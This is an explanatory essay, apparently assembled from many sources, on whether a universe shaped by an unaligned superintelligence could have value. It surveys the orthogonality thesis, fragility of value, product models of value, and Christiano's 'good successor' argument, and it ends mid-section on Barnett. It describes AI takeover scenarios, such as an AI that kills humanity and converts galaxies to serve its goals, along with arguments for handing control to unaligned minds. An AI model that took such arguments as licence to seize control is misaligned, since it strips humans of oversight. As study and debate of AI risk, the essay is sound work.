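# Whether the universe a superintelligence would prefer can be judged valuable from a human standpoint

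## What is being judged, and by what standard

A superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that far outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task. If it had goals of its own and nobody could stop it, it might eventually rearrange much of the matter and energy within its reach, on Earth and then around other stars, to serve those goals. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how humans should regard the result. Some expect it to contain little or nothing of value, others think it could be as good as anything humans would make, and a few doubt that human standards apply to it at all. Which view is right affects how much the world would lose if people built a superintelligence and failed to give it the goals they intended.

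The object being judged is an arrangement, which is the form an agent gives to the matter and energy it controls, including any minds and processes in it. A galaxy full of cities and a cloud of cold gas are both arrangements. An arrangement includes what happens over time as well as where things are at a given moment.

### What a machine could want

An agent has a final preference for what it wants for its own sake, and an instrumental preference for what it wants as a means to something else. Most people want money instrumentally and want the company of their friends at least partly for itself. A machine can have a final preference without feeling anything, as long as its choices reliably steer towards an outcome that it does not pursue as a means to something else.

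Final and instrumental preferences can fill a universe with very different things. In *Friendly AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to play the board game Go as well as possible. It would be rational for it to turn the Solar System into a gigantic computer and then settle the cosmos in search of more computing power. Its final preference concerns a board game, but almost everything an observer would see in that universe is there as a means to playing it well.

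The usual view of what final preferences a very capable machine could have is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that intelligence and final goals vary independently, so an agent of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. His examples of possible goals are counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating the digits of pi forever, and maximising the number of paperclips. He allows for some exceptions. A system with very low intelligence may lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent system with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

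Because the thesis defines intelligence so narrowly, it leaves many philosophical questions open. Bostrom borrows a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future suffering unless it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought such a man irrational, but Bostrom needs only the possibility that he could still be an excellent planner. Similarly, a machine might plan superbly but lack whatever faculty a mind needs to grasp objective moral facts, if any exist.

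The thesis also leaves open whether any goal is good. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), presents it as a claim about which designs are possible. It does not amount to moral relativism, and accepting that someone could build a paperclip-maximising machine does not imply that paperclips are valuable. The thesis also does not predict which goals real machines will have.

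### Tegmark's physics argument

In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Tegmark (2014) noted that winning a chess game is a clear goal because its context and time horizon are limited, whereas the entire future of life is limited only by the laws of physics. Quantum effects aside, he argued, a truly well-defined goal for the whole universe would specify how all its particles should be arranged at the end of time. But physics does not clearly define an end of time, and an arrangement reached earlier would typically not last.

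A goal can avoid that difficulty by ranking whole histories instead of final states. Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer* describes an imaginary agent whose score is the number of seconds each paperclip lasts, added up over all the paperclips that exist in the lifetime of the universe. The sum must stay finite to rank one history above another, and someone must still define "paperclip" in physical terms, but the goal makes sense even if the universe has no final moment.

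Tegmark's larger difficulty is about value. Suppose we want to give the machine a function that scores the goodness of every possible arrangement of particles, with higher scores for arrangements that some representative human prefers. There are more than a googolplex (a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) of these arrangements. The vast majority contain no stars, planets or people, and humans have no experience of anything like them, "so who is to say how 'good' they are?"

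Tegmark argues that humans have preferences only because of evolution, and that the words "good", "meaningful" and "happy" derive from that process. Nothing guarantees that a superintelligence would find such words precisely definable. In his example, a machine is told to maximise the number of human souls that go to heaven. It begins by encouraging compassion and church attendance. Then it gains a complete scientific understanding of humans and discovers that there are no souls, so its goal no longer refers to anything. The goal "maximise the meaningfulness of human life" might also turn out to refer to nothing.

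One could start instead from quantities that physics can define, and Tegmark lists several:

- entropy, roughly the degree of disorder;
- the fraction of all matter that takes the form of one organism, whether humans or the bacterium *E. coli*;
- "causal entropy", a measure that stands in for how many future opportunities remain open;
- the machine's ability to predict the future;
- the computational capacity of the universe;
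- integrated information, a quantity that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi identifies with the amount of consciousness.

None of these candidate goals is clearly something to want more of. Without gravity, maximum entropy is heat death, a state in which everything is uniform and nothing changes. Consciousness comes closest to an exception, since a universe without it has no meaning on most reasonable definitions of "meaning". But more consciousness is not always better, as Tegmark shows by comparing 10 billion people in unbearable suffering with 9 billion who are happy. He doesn't object to the other candidates individually, but argues that physics provides no basis for choosing one over the rest. He concludes that nobody has yet found a final goal for the universe that is both definable and desirable.

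Anyone who judges a very strange universe must use concepts that formed in a very different setting and that nobody can define exactly. This part of the argument holds up, but others are weaker. The number of strange arrangements matters little, because the ones in dispute are not picked at random but are the tiny, peculiar selection that a powerful agent would choose. Inexperience does not rule out judgement entirely either, since Tegmark calls heat death boring though nobody has lived through it. He also measures desirability largely by whether humanity survives, which is one of several possible standards and settles in advance that a universe without humans is a failure.

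### Three questions inside "who is to say?"

Tegmark's phrase can express three separate doubts, and people who argue about the value of alien universes often slide from one to another.

If a universe were devoted to an activity that no human could follow, judging its value would raise three questions. The first is a question of meaning, whether human standards apply to it at all. Someone may doubt that they do, just as the rules of chess don't apply to a tennis serve. The second is a question of knowledge. Someone may accept that the standards give a verdict but doubt that we could ever find it, since that would require a mind able to follow the activity. The third is whether the verdict would probably be good, bad or worthless.

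People can make an informed estimate of a quantity even if they can't work out its exact value. In Bostrom's example, Boracay has a roughly definite number of grains of sand at this moment, and although nobody knows the number, anyone can be confident that it exceeds a million. A person might likewise hold that an alien universe has a definite value by human standards, that no human could work it out, and that it is very probably close to zero. But if human standards yield no verdict on that universe, there is no value to estimate.

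A verdict also needs a baseline to compare the universe with. "Worthless" means no better than an empty universe, and "bad" means worse than one. A universe may be better than an empty one and still far worse than a future that humans run, so the choice of baseline can reverse the verdict. In the online discussion *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?*, one commenter says that a universe of paperclips would at least be a sign that humans once existed. Another would stop preferring the paperclips if the alternative were life somewhere between trilobites and australopithecines, closer to australopithecines.

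### Present, idealised, narrow and cosmopolitan standards

"By human standards" is ambiguous too. It may refer to the values people hold now or to their idealised values, the ones they would hold with more knowledge, time and reflection. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* illustrates the difference with someone who wants revenge on the Capulets, the family in *Romeo and Juliet*. A long talk about what revenge does to civilisations over the centuries might persuade him to give it up. Another person campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes she does so out of kindness. If she could read a printout of her emotions, she would find a good deal of bitterness towards people who wear them, and would change her mind. In both cases, whether the act is good depends on whether it is judged by the person's present values or their idealised ones.

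The human standpoint can also be narrow or cosmopolitan. From a narrow standpoint, a good future must contain humans, or creatures much like them, living in ways we recognise. A cosmopolitan is open to valuing strange minds and unfamiliar ways of life. Arbital's *Cosmopolitan value* supports the cosmopolitan view by pointing out that people have repeatedly met strangers, found their customs repugnant or confusing, and later come to see that the strangers had good things of their own. A cosmopolitan accepts this lesson before meeting any aliens. Their civilisation might look bizarre to us and seem to contain little worth having, but if we really understood it we would see "a galaxy no less to be valued than our own".

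That last claim connects the two distinctions, since it is a prediction that better understanding would widen human sympathies. The prediction may be right, but someone could reflect for a very long time and still care mainly about humans, so "idealised" and "cosmopolitan" don't mean the same thing.

Cosmopolitanism does not require approving of whatever an AI wants. Arbital reports that some alignment theorists are used to hearing that their wish to shape an AI's goals is a kind of chauvinism in favour of biological life. They reply that they would be happy with an intergalactic civilisation of non-organic beings who enjoy their lives in ways we could not understand, but they do not expect a paperclip maximiser to produce one. By their account, the two sides disagree about what such an AI would produce, and may care about an equally wide range of beings.

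### Why "paperclips"

According to *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, an entry on LessWrong, a web forum where much of this debate takes place, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky first used the paperclip example on a mailing list. An early printed use is in Bostrom's 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Paperclips suited the purpose because they carry no emotional charge and nobody was likely to build a paperclip-maximizing machine.

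Yudkowsky has since said that he meant the paperclip story to be about a machine whose designers aim at some other goal, but whose internal processes settle on one that looks completely arbitrary to humans, such as a certain shape of molecule. The newer name, "squiggle maximiser", reflects this meaning. Many readers had taken the story to be about a factory owner who carelessly tells a machine to make paperclips and is obeyed too well. The machine's goal need not be simple. A comment on Arbital's entry describes a machine that pursues something not quite in line with human preferences so hard that the outcome is as worthless to us as literal paperclips would be.

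Arbital defines a paperclip as a configuration of matter that we would find "worthless even from a very cosmopolitan perspective". A clock the size of a solar system would qualify if even the most generous and best-informed human could find nothing in it to value. This definition makes "a universe of paperclips is worthless" true by stipulation, but it leaves open how many of the things a superintelligence might want are paperclips in this sense.

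### Four test cases

Four imaginary universes help keep the argument concrete. Each is the end result of a superintelligence getting what it wanted, and none contains humans.

The paperclip universe consists of identical molecular squiggles, each as small as the machine's definition of a squiggle allows. They fill every star system the machine could reach. The machine kept no minds, and when it finished, it converted its last processors into squiggles too, so no one is left to see them.

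In the universe of identical blissful minds, the machine has found the smallest physical system that can feel intense pleasure and has run as many copies as matter and energy permit. Every copy feels the same happy moment, which starts again as soon as it ends. None of them has a memory, a friend or anything to do. Someone who thinks that pleasure is the only good, and that each copy's pleasure counts in full, must rate this universe extremely highly. The philosopher Will MacAskill disagrees with that view in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He thinks that variety is valuable in itself and that further copies of the same life add less and less value, so the best future would not repeat even the best life over and over.

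The universe of theorem-provers is one vast computer that derives theorems, checks and stores the proofs, and goes on to harder ones. By stipulation it has no experience of any kind, so nobody has enjoyed any of the proofs, though some are deep and would delight a mathematician. LessWrong's entry describes a similar AI, which might convert all available mass into computers to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a celebrated conjecture about prime numbers. For that AI the computers are a means to one proof, whereas the machine in the test case pursues theorems endlessly for their own sake.

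The last case is the alien civilisation with its own projects. Conscious beings of many kinds live around millions of stars, and they have loyalties, quarrels and projects that outlast generations. A human visitor could not tell what most of the projects are for. One people, say, has spent ten thousand years adjusting the magnetic field of its sun, and its members grieve when the pattern fails. The beings feel and care, as humans do, but what they care about is foreign to us.

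There are four positions on what a superintelligence would make and how to judge it. Yudkowsky and some other alignment theorists hold that almost any final preference that humans had not carefully shaped would end in paperclips, because a future optimised for values even slightly different from ours would lose nearly all its value. Another view is that an unaligned AI, one that is not trying to do what humans want, could well make something closer to the alien civilisation, and that we might have good reason to welcome it. Some moral realists, who believe that certain things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks or wants, add that a superintelligence may perceive value more accurately than we do, so its disagreement with us would be evidence that we are wrong. The sceptical position is that human standards, even idealised ones, do not definitely settle the value of a universe sufficiently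 unlike our own.

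## The case that almost every non-human preference leads to a worthless universe

Yudkowsky made the best-known case for expecting a worthless universe from almost any non-human preference in *Value is Fragile* (2009), a short essay that relies on most of what he had written for the blog *Overcoming Bias*. He claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it have a "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are, roughly, the standards people use to criticise and revise their morals.

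Yudkowsky writes as a cosmopolitan. He expects that if things go well, there will be beings with aims he could never understand, so he would presumably welcome an alien civilisation with its own projects. But he denies that a machine whose goals were not derived from human values would create such a civilisation.

### Losing one value at a time

The argument begins with the claim that human value has many parts and that losing certain ones would ruin everything. Yudkowsky imagines several minds that share almost all human values but lack one. A mind that never gets bored finds the best experience it can have and replays it until the end of time. Another wants the feelings that humans most enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. The last cares about everything humans care about except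 experience, so it makes real discoveries but nobody is conscious to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits he does not know whether this last mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him somewhat.

He claims that more than one such loss would be fatal, not that every one would be. Even that depends on readers sharing his reactions. The mind that never gets bored produces something very like the universe of identical blissful minds, and people who value only pleasure would find nothing missing from it. Each example also removes a value completely, whereas a mind that liked variety slightly less than we do might still make a universe we would enjoy.

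A machine that lacked one of these values would have no reason to add it, because it would judge any change to its goals by the goals it already has. Some people expect a superintelligence to notice that endless repetition is pointless and rewrite its goals, but by its existing goals repetition is fine. Yudkowsky also doubts that the usefulness of boredom would lead every mind to develop it, since a machine can explore its options for a while and then stick with the best one it has found.

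### Where the standard of improvement comes from

Human morals have often improved when people let go of old prejudices, but Yudkowsky argues that this is no reason to let go of human morals altogether. He says that people abandon an old rule because of some higher rule. Someone who turns against slavery, for instance, already cares about something that slavery violates. If we gave up every rule, we would have no way to tell a better future from a worse one. A change in our morals counts as an improvement only by some criterion, which Yudkowsky says exists physically in human brains and nowhere else.

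He thinks the taste for strange minds is also a human value. People who try to be cosmopolitan set aside the goals that seem obviously human, but they still prefer beings who are sentient, enjoy their lives, learn, choose freely and don't repeat the same moment forever. These preferences are so familiar that people rarely notice them. When asked to picture an alien future, they picture one whose inhabitants already have these qualities.

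The last step is that valuable things exist because somebody who values them works to create them. Yudkowsky thinks we won't get a wonderful universe unless something in it is trying to make it wonderful, just as a paperclip maximiser won't get paperclips unless something makes them.

Two of these steps need more support. Even if the criterion of value is in human brains, many things might still meet it. A person's taste in music is in his head, yet he can love songs by strangers who never heard of him. To conclude that a machine would fill the universe with something as worthless as paperclips, Yudkowsky also needs the claim that very few of the goals it might have would produce anything we would rate highly. He says that the vast majority of possible goal-maximisers would settle into repetition. But engineers don't pick a machine's goals at random from the set of all possible goals, so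 the proportion of possible minds that would do this is only weak evidence about the minds people will build.

The claim that valuable things need someone who values them also has at least one large exception. Natural selection has no goals, yet it produced creatures who love, learn and get bored. Yudkowsky acknowledges this when he calls the stupidity of evolution "morally miraculous". His claim is more convincing for a universe controlled by one powerful agent, because the agent would want to use the matter and energy that something unplanned might otherwise arise from.

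### Why tolerance does not come free

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restated the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). In its online supplement, *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they answer people who would accept replacement by machines. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. According to *The New York Times*, the Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life.

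Yudkowsky and Soares call their own values cosmopolitan but argue that most possible minds don't share this attitude. A superintelligence that saw no value in other perspectives would probably want all the resources it could reach, and then no other civilisation could exist in its region of the universe. They call this a cosmic version of the paradox of tolerance, because someone who wants a diverse universe can't hand control of it to a mind that would make it uniform. They add that a rich civilisation might one day choose to include a few minds with no interest in variety or sentience, as long as none of them had absolute power.

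Soares challenges a more specific hope in a 2023 parable, which the supplement reprints. An AI engineer is sure that an advanced AI's goals will be complicated, which reassures him because he values complexity. The AI then becomes superintelligent, burns everyone on Earth for fuel and fills the galaxies with puppet shows. Human-shaped figures perform dances that satisfy abstract drives left over from the AI's training. No two of their utterances are alike, so the shows are complex in the technical sense, but nobody watches them and the AI has never felt anything.

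The parable shows that complexity isn't enough to make a universe valuable. The digits of pi never settle into a repeating pattern, and a galaxy full of them would be no better than a galaxy full of paperclips. But much of the parable's horror comes from the murders and from the assumption that nobody feels anything. If the puppets enjoyed their dances and cared about one another, many readers would hesitate to call the universe worthless, even though the AI's goal would be just as strange.

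Yudkowsky and Soares defend that stipulation in *Losing the Future*, another part of the supplement, but with less confidence than the parable suggests. They point out that Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would not have played better if its designers had given it pleasure and pain. Their best guess is that a superintelligence could also manage without consciousness, and would then create it only if it wanted consciousness for its own sake. If forced to give a number, they would put the chance that it would care about consciousness at significantly less than 50 percent, and the chance that it would care about happy experiences lower still. They also say they would not be shocked if it cared about either. They think an AI is more likely to end up valuing pleasure than humour, for example, because pleasure may be part of a simple solution to problems that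 many minds face.

That is a much weaker forecast than "almost nothing of worth", unless a universe of conscious beings could still be nearly worthless. Yudkowsky and Soares think that endless copies of the smallest brain able to feel maximum pleasure would be an incomprehensible tragedy. But they are comparing that outcome with the richer future people could have had, and the verdict would be different if the comparison were with an empty universe.

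Soares thinks some non-human minds would produce much worse outcomes than others. In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, he expects humanity's current approach to AI to turn out drastically worse than a random alien species would. He also finds it plausible, though harder to predict, that the aliens would do drastically worse than humans without AI, even by cosmopolitan standards. So for him, the outcome depends mainly on how a mind acquires its goals, and much less on whether the mind is human.

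### Goals that are nearly right

"Value is fragile" can mean that a goal unrelated to human values would produce nothing we value, or that even a goal very close to human values would produce almost nothing we value. The first claim is much easier to defend, since a machine that cares only about molecular squiggles has no reason to make anyone happy. But people often infer from fragility that an AI's goals must match ours exactly, which requires the second claim.

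In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the argument that almost every non-human preference leads to a worthless universe. He quotes Yudkowsky's claim that if you had an exact thousand-byte description of worthwhile happiness and started to change it, the value of what an AI made from it would fall off rapidly. Carlsmith also cites the AI researcher Katja Grace, who observed that the examples in Yudkowsky's essay are rather specific kinds of small change. One of them, deleting boredom altogether, may not resemble most small changes.

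The closest thing to a general argument that Carlsmith has seen is extremal Goodhart, a version of Goodhart's law. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. For example, while restaurant owners can raise their ratings only by cooking better, the ratings are a decent guide to the food. If owners learn to forge reviews, the highest-rated restaurant is probably the one that is best at forging them.

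A superintelligence with a slightly wrong goal would be in a similar position. In familiar situations, the slightly wrong goal and the right one lead to much the same choices. But a superintelligence can choose from a vastly larger set of arrangements, and across most of that set the two goals may rank arrangements in nearly unrelated ways. If so, we should expect the arrangement that scores highest on the wrong goal to be about as good as one picked at random, and most random arrangements are dull.

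Carlsmith says that this argument is not conclusive, and that its defenders need to say much more about when and why the two goals would favour very different universes. Sometimes they clearly wouldn't. Suppose one machine wants exactly what we want and another wants the same plus slightly more blue in every sunset. The second machine's favourite universe would be almost as good as the first's, however hard it searched, because its goal still includes everything in ours. The danger comes from goals that omit something we value or replace it with a sign of it, because a powerful search can then discard the thing itself and still fully satisfy the goal.

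How hard an agent searches also matters. An agent that wants at least one paperclip can make it and leave the galaxies alone, while one that wants as many as possible can't leave any matter unused. The fragility of value also differs from disagreement about values. Two people with different opinions might come to share idealised values, and each would then be content with the other's ideal universe even if value were extremely fragile.

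### Product or average

The value a partly right goal would preserve depends heavily on how the parts of value combine. Suppose ten things matter, such as happiness, variety, freedom and knowledge, and we score each from 0 (absent) to 1 (as good as it could be). Suppose also that a machine's choices leave the scores to chance, so that each is independent of the others and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

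If the value of the universe is the average of the ten scores, its mean is 0.5, and only about one universe in 3.6 million scores below 0.1. If the value is instead the product of the scores, its mean is ½ to the tenth power, or about 0.001. The median is lower, at about 0.00006, because a few high-scoring universes pull up the mean. Only about one universe in 7,000 scores above 0.1. The machine and the ten scores are the same in both cases, so the choice of formula alone determines whether a typical universe has about half the possible value or almost none.

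Other formulas give results in between:

| How the ten scores combine | Mean over random universes | All ten scores at 0.5 | Nine scores at 0.9, one at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Tenth root of the product | 0.39 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Product of three essential scores, times the average of the other seven | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 if the missing one is essential, otherwise 0.56 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.81 |

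The formula with three essential scores is probably closest to what Yudkowsky says, since he thinks some losses would destroy all value and others would not. It seems reasonable that experience multiplies the other goods, because freedom may be worth nothing to a being that feels nothing. Music and friendship look more like separate goods whose values add together.

Taking the tenth root of the product doesn't change how universes rank, and a single zero still makes the whole score zero, but a typical universe now scores 0.39. Someone can therefore agree with Yudkowsky that one missing value would ruin the future and still expect random universes to be fairly good, because random scores are almost never exactly zero. The disagreement is then about how likely a machine's goal is to entirely omit something essential. In the paperclip universe all ten scores are zero, so every formula in the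 table makes it worthless. The choice of formula matters most for goals that partly overlap with ours.

The mean of the product also halves with every factor we add, so splitting happiness into intensity, duration and depth cuts the expected value of the future to a quarter without changing anything in it. The result depends, too, on the scores being independent. If all ten always rose and fell together, the mean of the product would be 1/11, or about 0.09, which is roughly ninety times higher. The scores may well be correlated, since a mind that cares whether others are happy may also care whether they are free.

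### How narrow the target is

In *No Easy Eutopia*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) use the same kind of product to consider how good the future would be if humanity survived. They are as concerned with human mistakes as with machines. They call a future "mostly great" if it achieves at least half the value of the best feasible future, which they define as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

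In their example, six factors have the values 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the single low factor brings the product down to 0.021. Forethought's *Better Futures* sets out a version with five random factors, where the mean product is about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to a person whose life is going well except for chronic pain. That person is one problem away from one of the best possible lives, but their wellbeing may be much closer to that of an average person.

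They define quantities of value through gambles. A perfect future is more than twice as good as some other future if a coin toss between perfection and extinction is better than the other future for certain. The choice between the product and its tenth root therefore affects which gambles are worth taking. If all ten of a universe's scores are 0.5, someone who measures value by the product should give that universe up for a one-in-a-thousand chance of a perfect one, with extinction otherwise, while someone who uses the tenth root would want better than even odds. Few people would take the one-in-a-thousand gamble, which is some evidence against measuring value by the product of ten scores.

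Moorhouse and MacAskill also ask which moral views make a mostly great future easy to reach, and find few. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, a perfect society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of what is possible, since about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Even a civilisation that filled all of them would probably fall far short, because the best uses of matter may be many times better than merely good ones.

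Other views put an upper limit on how much good the future can contain. This makes a great future easier to reach, but if these views count good and bad things separately, a small amount of bad can prevent one. Suppose one happy solar system gets us halfway to the limit and bad things count as heavily as good ones. A single solar system's worth of misery, anywhere in 20 billion galaxies, would then keep the future from being mostly great. Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the limit allows a great future to contain more bad. But then a future with a million galaxies of good things, a million galaxies of equally weighty bad things, and one happy solar system could count as mostly great, which Moorhouse and MacAskill find strange.

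This supports Yudkowsky's claim that the target is small, but it doesn't make near-misses worthless. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns that a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best possible value may sound barren when it isn't. Our own world, even without any harm or pain, might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could. The median universe in the ten-factor example achieves 0.00006 of the best possible value. If value is proportional to resources, that fraction of the best that 20 billion galaxies could offer equals the value of more than a million galaxies at their best. This would be a terrible loss compared with perfection, but far better than an empty universe.

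Even a small target can be hit by someone who aims at it. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also from Forethought, points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers aim to build them. This gives little reason for optimism about a machine that isn't aiming at anything we value, but it gives more if the machine's makers have given it some of our goals, even imperfectly.

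The product model also leaves out universes that are worse than nothing, which the forum post *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calls a major mistake. The formula can't easily include them, because two negative scores multiply to make a positive one, so a universe full of both suffering and oppression could come out as good. A proper estimate of the value of what an unaligned AI would do needs to count suffering, and could be negative.

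### Whether most humans would fail the same test

Carlsmith points out that the Goodhart argument applies to any two goals that differ slightly, including the goals of two people. Some of his friends would be happy to repeat the best experience forever, or to live in a machine that made them feel as if they had friends and achievements. Yudkowsky uses these same attitudes to illustrate the loss of all value. If the friends still held them after reflection, they would be paperclip maximisers by Yudkowsky's standard.

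Even people who reason very similarly can want opposite things on a large scale. A classical utilitarian wants as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while a negative utilitarian wants only to reduce suffering. They may give to the same charities today, but if they controlled the universe, the first would fill it with bliss and the second might prefer it empty. Selfish people's preferences conflict more simply, since Bob wants good things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally.

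Carlsmith finds the same difficulty in the usual account of how AIs come to have bad goals. Soares expects the first powerful AIs to be a tangle of conflicting drives, and thinks their final values will depend on the details of how they resolve those conflicts. Yudkowsky adds that the world corrects a mind's false beliefs but does not correct its values in the same way. Both descriptions seem to apply to humans too. If small differences in values are enough to make the future worthless, each person should distrust everyone else who might control it, and perhaps also the person they will be after reading a moving book. Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky accepts this conclusion, but Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky's assumptions push towards it.

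One reply is that humans would agree after enough reflection. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Another reply is that humans resemble each other far more than they resemble an AI, since they have similar bodies and genes and grow up in similar ways. That is surely true, but its defenders still have to show that the remaining differences are small enough.

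Carlsmith thinks that plenty of humans would make a universe much better than one full of paperclips. If he is right, a goal doesn't have to match ours exactly, and can differ in many ways while still producing a good deal that we value. Soares ranks alien species above current AI, which implies something similar, because evolved aliens would hardly share our values in every detail. Yudkowsky can still argue that a machine's goals would be too different from ours, but he would need evidence about the goals that machines acquire.

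After a million years of growth, even our own descendants could seem as meaningless to us as any AI's creations. The forum comment *on seeing the difference between profound and meaningless radically alien futures* replies that some of our projects, such as understanding the world or raising families, would continue in recognisable forms. We would also need to follow the arguments behind a million years of choices to judge the result fairly. Yet the comment concedes that if you reflected alone for that long, you would probably find the human world that had developed without you quite empty compared with what it could have been. You might even find the results of your own reflection silly if it had taken a different path. If so, confidence in a human future can't rest on the idea that careful reflection always leads to the same conclusions.

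Carlsmith suspects that much of the problem comes from imagining any single agent with total control. People have never shared one set of values, and they live together partly because laws, rivals and limited power stop anyone from imposing their ideal universe on the rest. But dividing power among many AIs would not be enough. At least some of the power would also have to belong to someone who wanted something good. If one AI wanted staples, another thumbtacks and a third paperclips, they might trade peacefully for billions of years and still make nothing we would value.

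## The case that an unaligned superintelligence could still make a good universe

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI "aligned" if it is trying to do what its operator wants, even if it misjudges what that is. An unaligned AI might therefore still have excellent aims of its own. In 2018 Christiano asked which unaligned AIs we should be happy to see flourish, and called them good successors.

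Christiano counts an AI as a good successor only if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. This requires much more than being better than extinction. If extinction is worth 0 and a future with an aligned AI is worth 1, the successor's universe must be worth more than 0.9.

If forced to guess, he would have said that the worth of what unaligned AIs want makes up for about a quarter of the value we lose by failing to align them. He thought further reflection could move that number to zero or above 90%. The guess is an average, so it is consistent with very different possibilities. One unaligned AI in four might be as good as an aligned one and the rest worthless, or every unaligned AI might be a quarter as good as an aligned one, in which case none would be a good successor.

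### Deserving care and wanting something good

A moral patient is a being whose welfare matters for its own sake. Christiano distinguishes being a moral patient from having preferences whose satisfaction is morally desirable. For example, it would be wrong to torture a sadist, but it would also be wrong to give him what he wants. Value can also exist without a moral patient. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, an essay on Christiano's argument written partly with GPT models, gives the example of an ecosystem, which some people consider valuable although it has no experiences.

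Christiano thinks an AI's preferences matter much more for the long-run future than whether it is a moral patient, because its preferences would shape everything it builds. He worries that people who rightly argue for treating conscious AIs well will also persuade others to welcome whatever those AIs choose to do. Companies may soon be able to design AIs to attract sympathy. If an AI seemed more human than humans do, anyone who doubted its aims would look like a monster.

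He suspects that people who trust our AI "descendants" are thinking of children. He thinks corporations are an equally good comparison, and that an automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe maximising some strange relative of profit. The value of this is far from obvious, he argues, though he does not claim it would be worthless. *Philosophical Cyborg* points out that the corporate comparison is also flawed, since a corporation has no experiences and an AI might.

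### The simulated civilisation

Christiano often met alignment researchers who believed that no unaligned AI could be a good successor. His first reply relies on the golden rule. He would be uneasy about the people of Earth harming the people of Alpha Centauri, for much the same reasons he would be uneasy about one country harming another. If alignment proved very hard, humans might have to choose between handing the universe to alien minds and running a serious risk of extinction. A good cosmic citizen might choose the alien minds, and would hope that aliens in the same position would do the same.

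His second reply is a thought experiment that he admits is implausible. Humans simulate a planet like Earth and keep restarting it until evolution produces an intelligent species. When its civilisation is slightly less mature than ours, the humans show the species the real world and hand over control. The simulated people are an unaligned AI in Christiano's sense, because they run on computers and nobody built them to do what we want. They would also think far faster than we do.

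If every civilisation in the universe did the same, each would give up its home and receive another from the aliens who had simulated it. If the civilisations are similar on average, nobody loses much in this exchange, and Christiano thinks it would be much better for everyone than a 10% chance of extinction.

The shuffle works less well if some civilisations cheat. A selfish one could keep its own planet and receive a second, so nice civilisations would steadily lose resources to selfish ones. Christiano proposes testing the simulated people before handing anything over, and releasing only those who would make the same offer to others. If one civilisation in ten passed, humans would need about ten attempts to find one that did.

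He adds an argument from self-interest. We may be inside such a simulation ourselves, with someone watching to see whether we are kind. If so, our willingness to hand control to simulated aliens would get us out. The argument works only if the people running the simulation can tell real kindness from a convincing act.

Critics who replied to Christiano doubted that anyone could carry out the test. A nice civilisation must hand control to other nice civilisations, so we would have to predict how the simulated people would judge simulated people of their own. We could not run the whole chain of simulations, because each has less computing power than the one that contains it. One critic thought that understanding alien societies well enough might be as hard as alignment itself. Christiano answered that we could rerun the aliens' history under many conditions, and even recruit some of them to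 explain how their society makes decisions. *Philosophical Cyborg* also raises the moral concern that the simulated people could suffer and their creators might feel little empathy for them.

Another critic suspected that the puzzle was only verbal. If we would gladly give the universe to these people, the critic argued, we must expect them to have values rather like ours, which makes them aligned in every way that matters. Christiano can call them unaligned under his narrow definition, but the critic is right that the example can prove only a limited amount. The civilisation came from a process like the one that produced us and then passed a test of niceness that we set. It is a counterexample to the claim that no unaligned AI could be a good successor, but we can learn little from it about minds that nobody selected for niceness.

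The case depends on how far a mind can differ from ours before its value falls. Christiano asks whether life on simulated planets would matter less if the planets were 10% smaller than real ones, or if the programmers nudged evolution towards intelligence. His weak intuition is that such details make no great difference. A neural network trained on text and rewards differs much more from evolved life, so Soares could accept everything Christiano concludes about the simulation and still expect much less from current AI than from evolved aliens.

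Christiano would still much rather build an aligned AI, because it keeps other options open. Humans who controlled one could spend as long as they liked working out what makes life worth living before deciding whether to hand over the galaxies, which they could not undo. He therefore treats a good successor as a plausible Plan B. He is also a little afraid of the subject, because it gives people an excuse to hope for the best when we have only one chance to find out whether that hope is justified.

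### Barnett's argument

In 2024 the researcher Matthew Barnett made a case that does not depend on an alien civilisation. He asked how a total utilitarian should compare a future shaped by unaligned AIs with one shaped by AIs that share human preferences. Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of welfare, regardless of who has it. Some measure welfare by conscious experience and others by the satisfaction of preferences.

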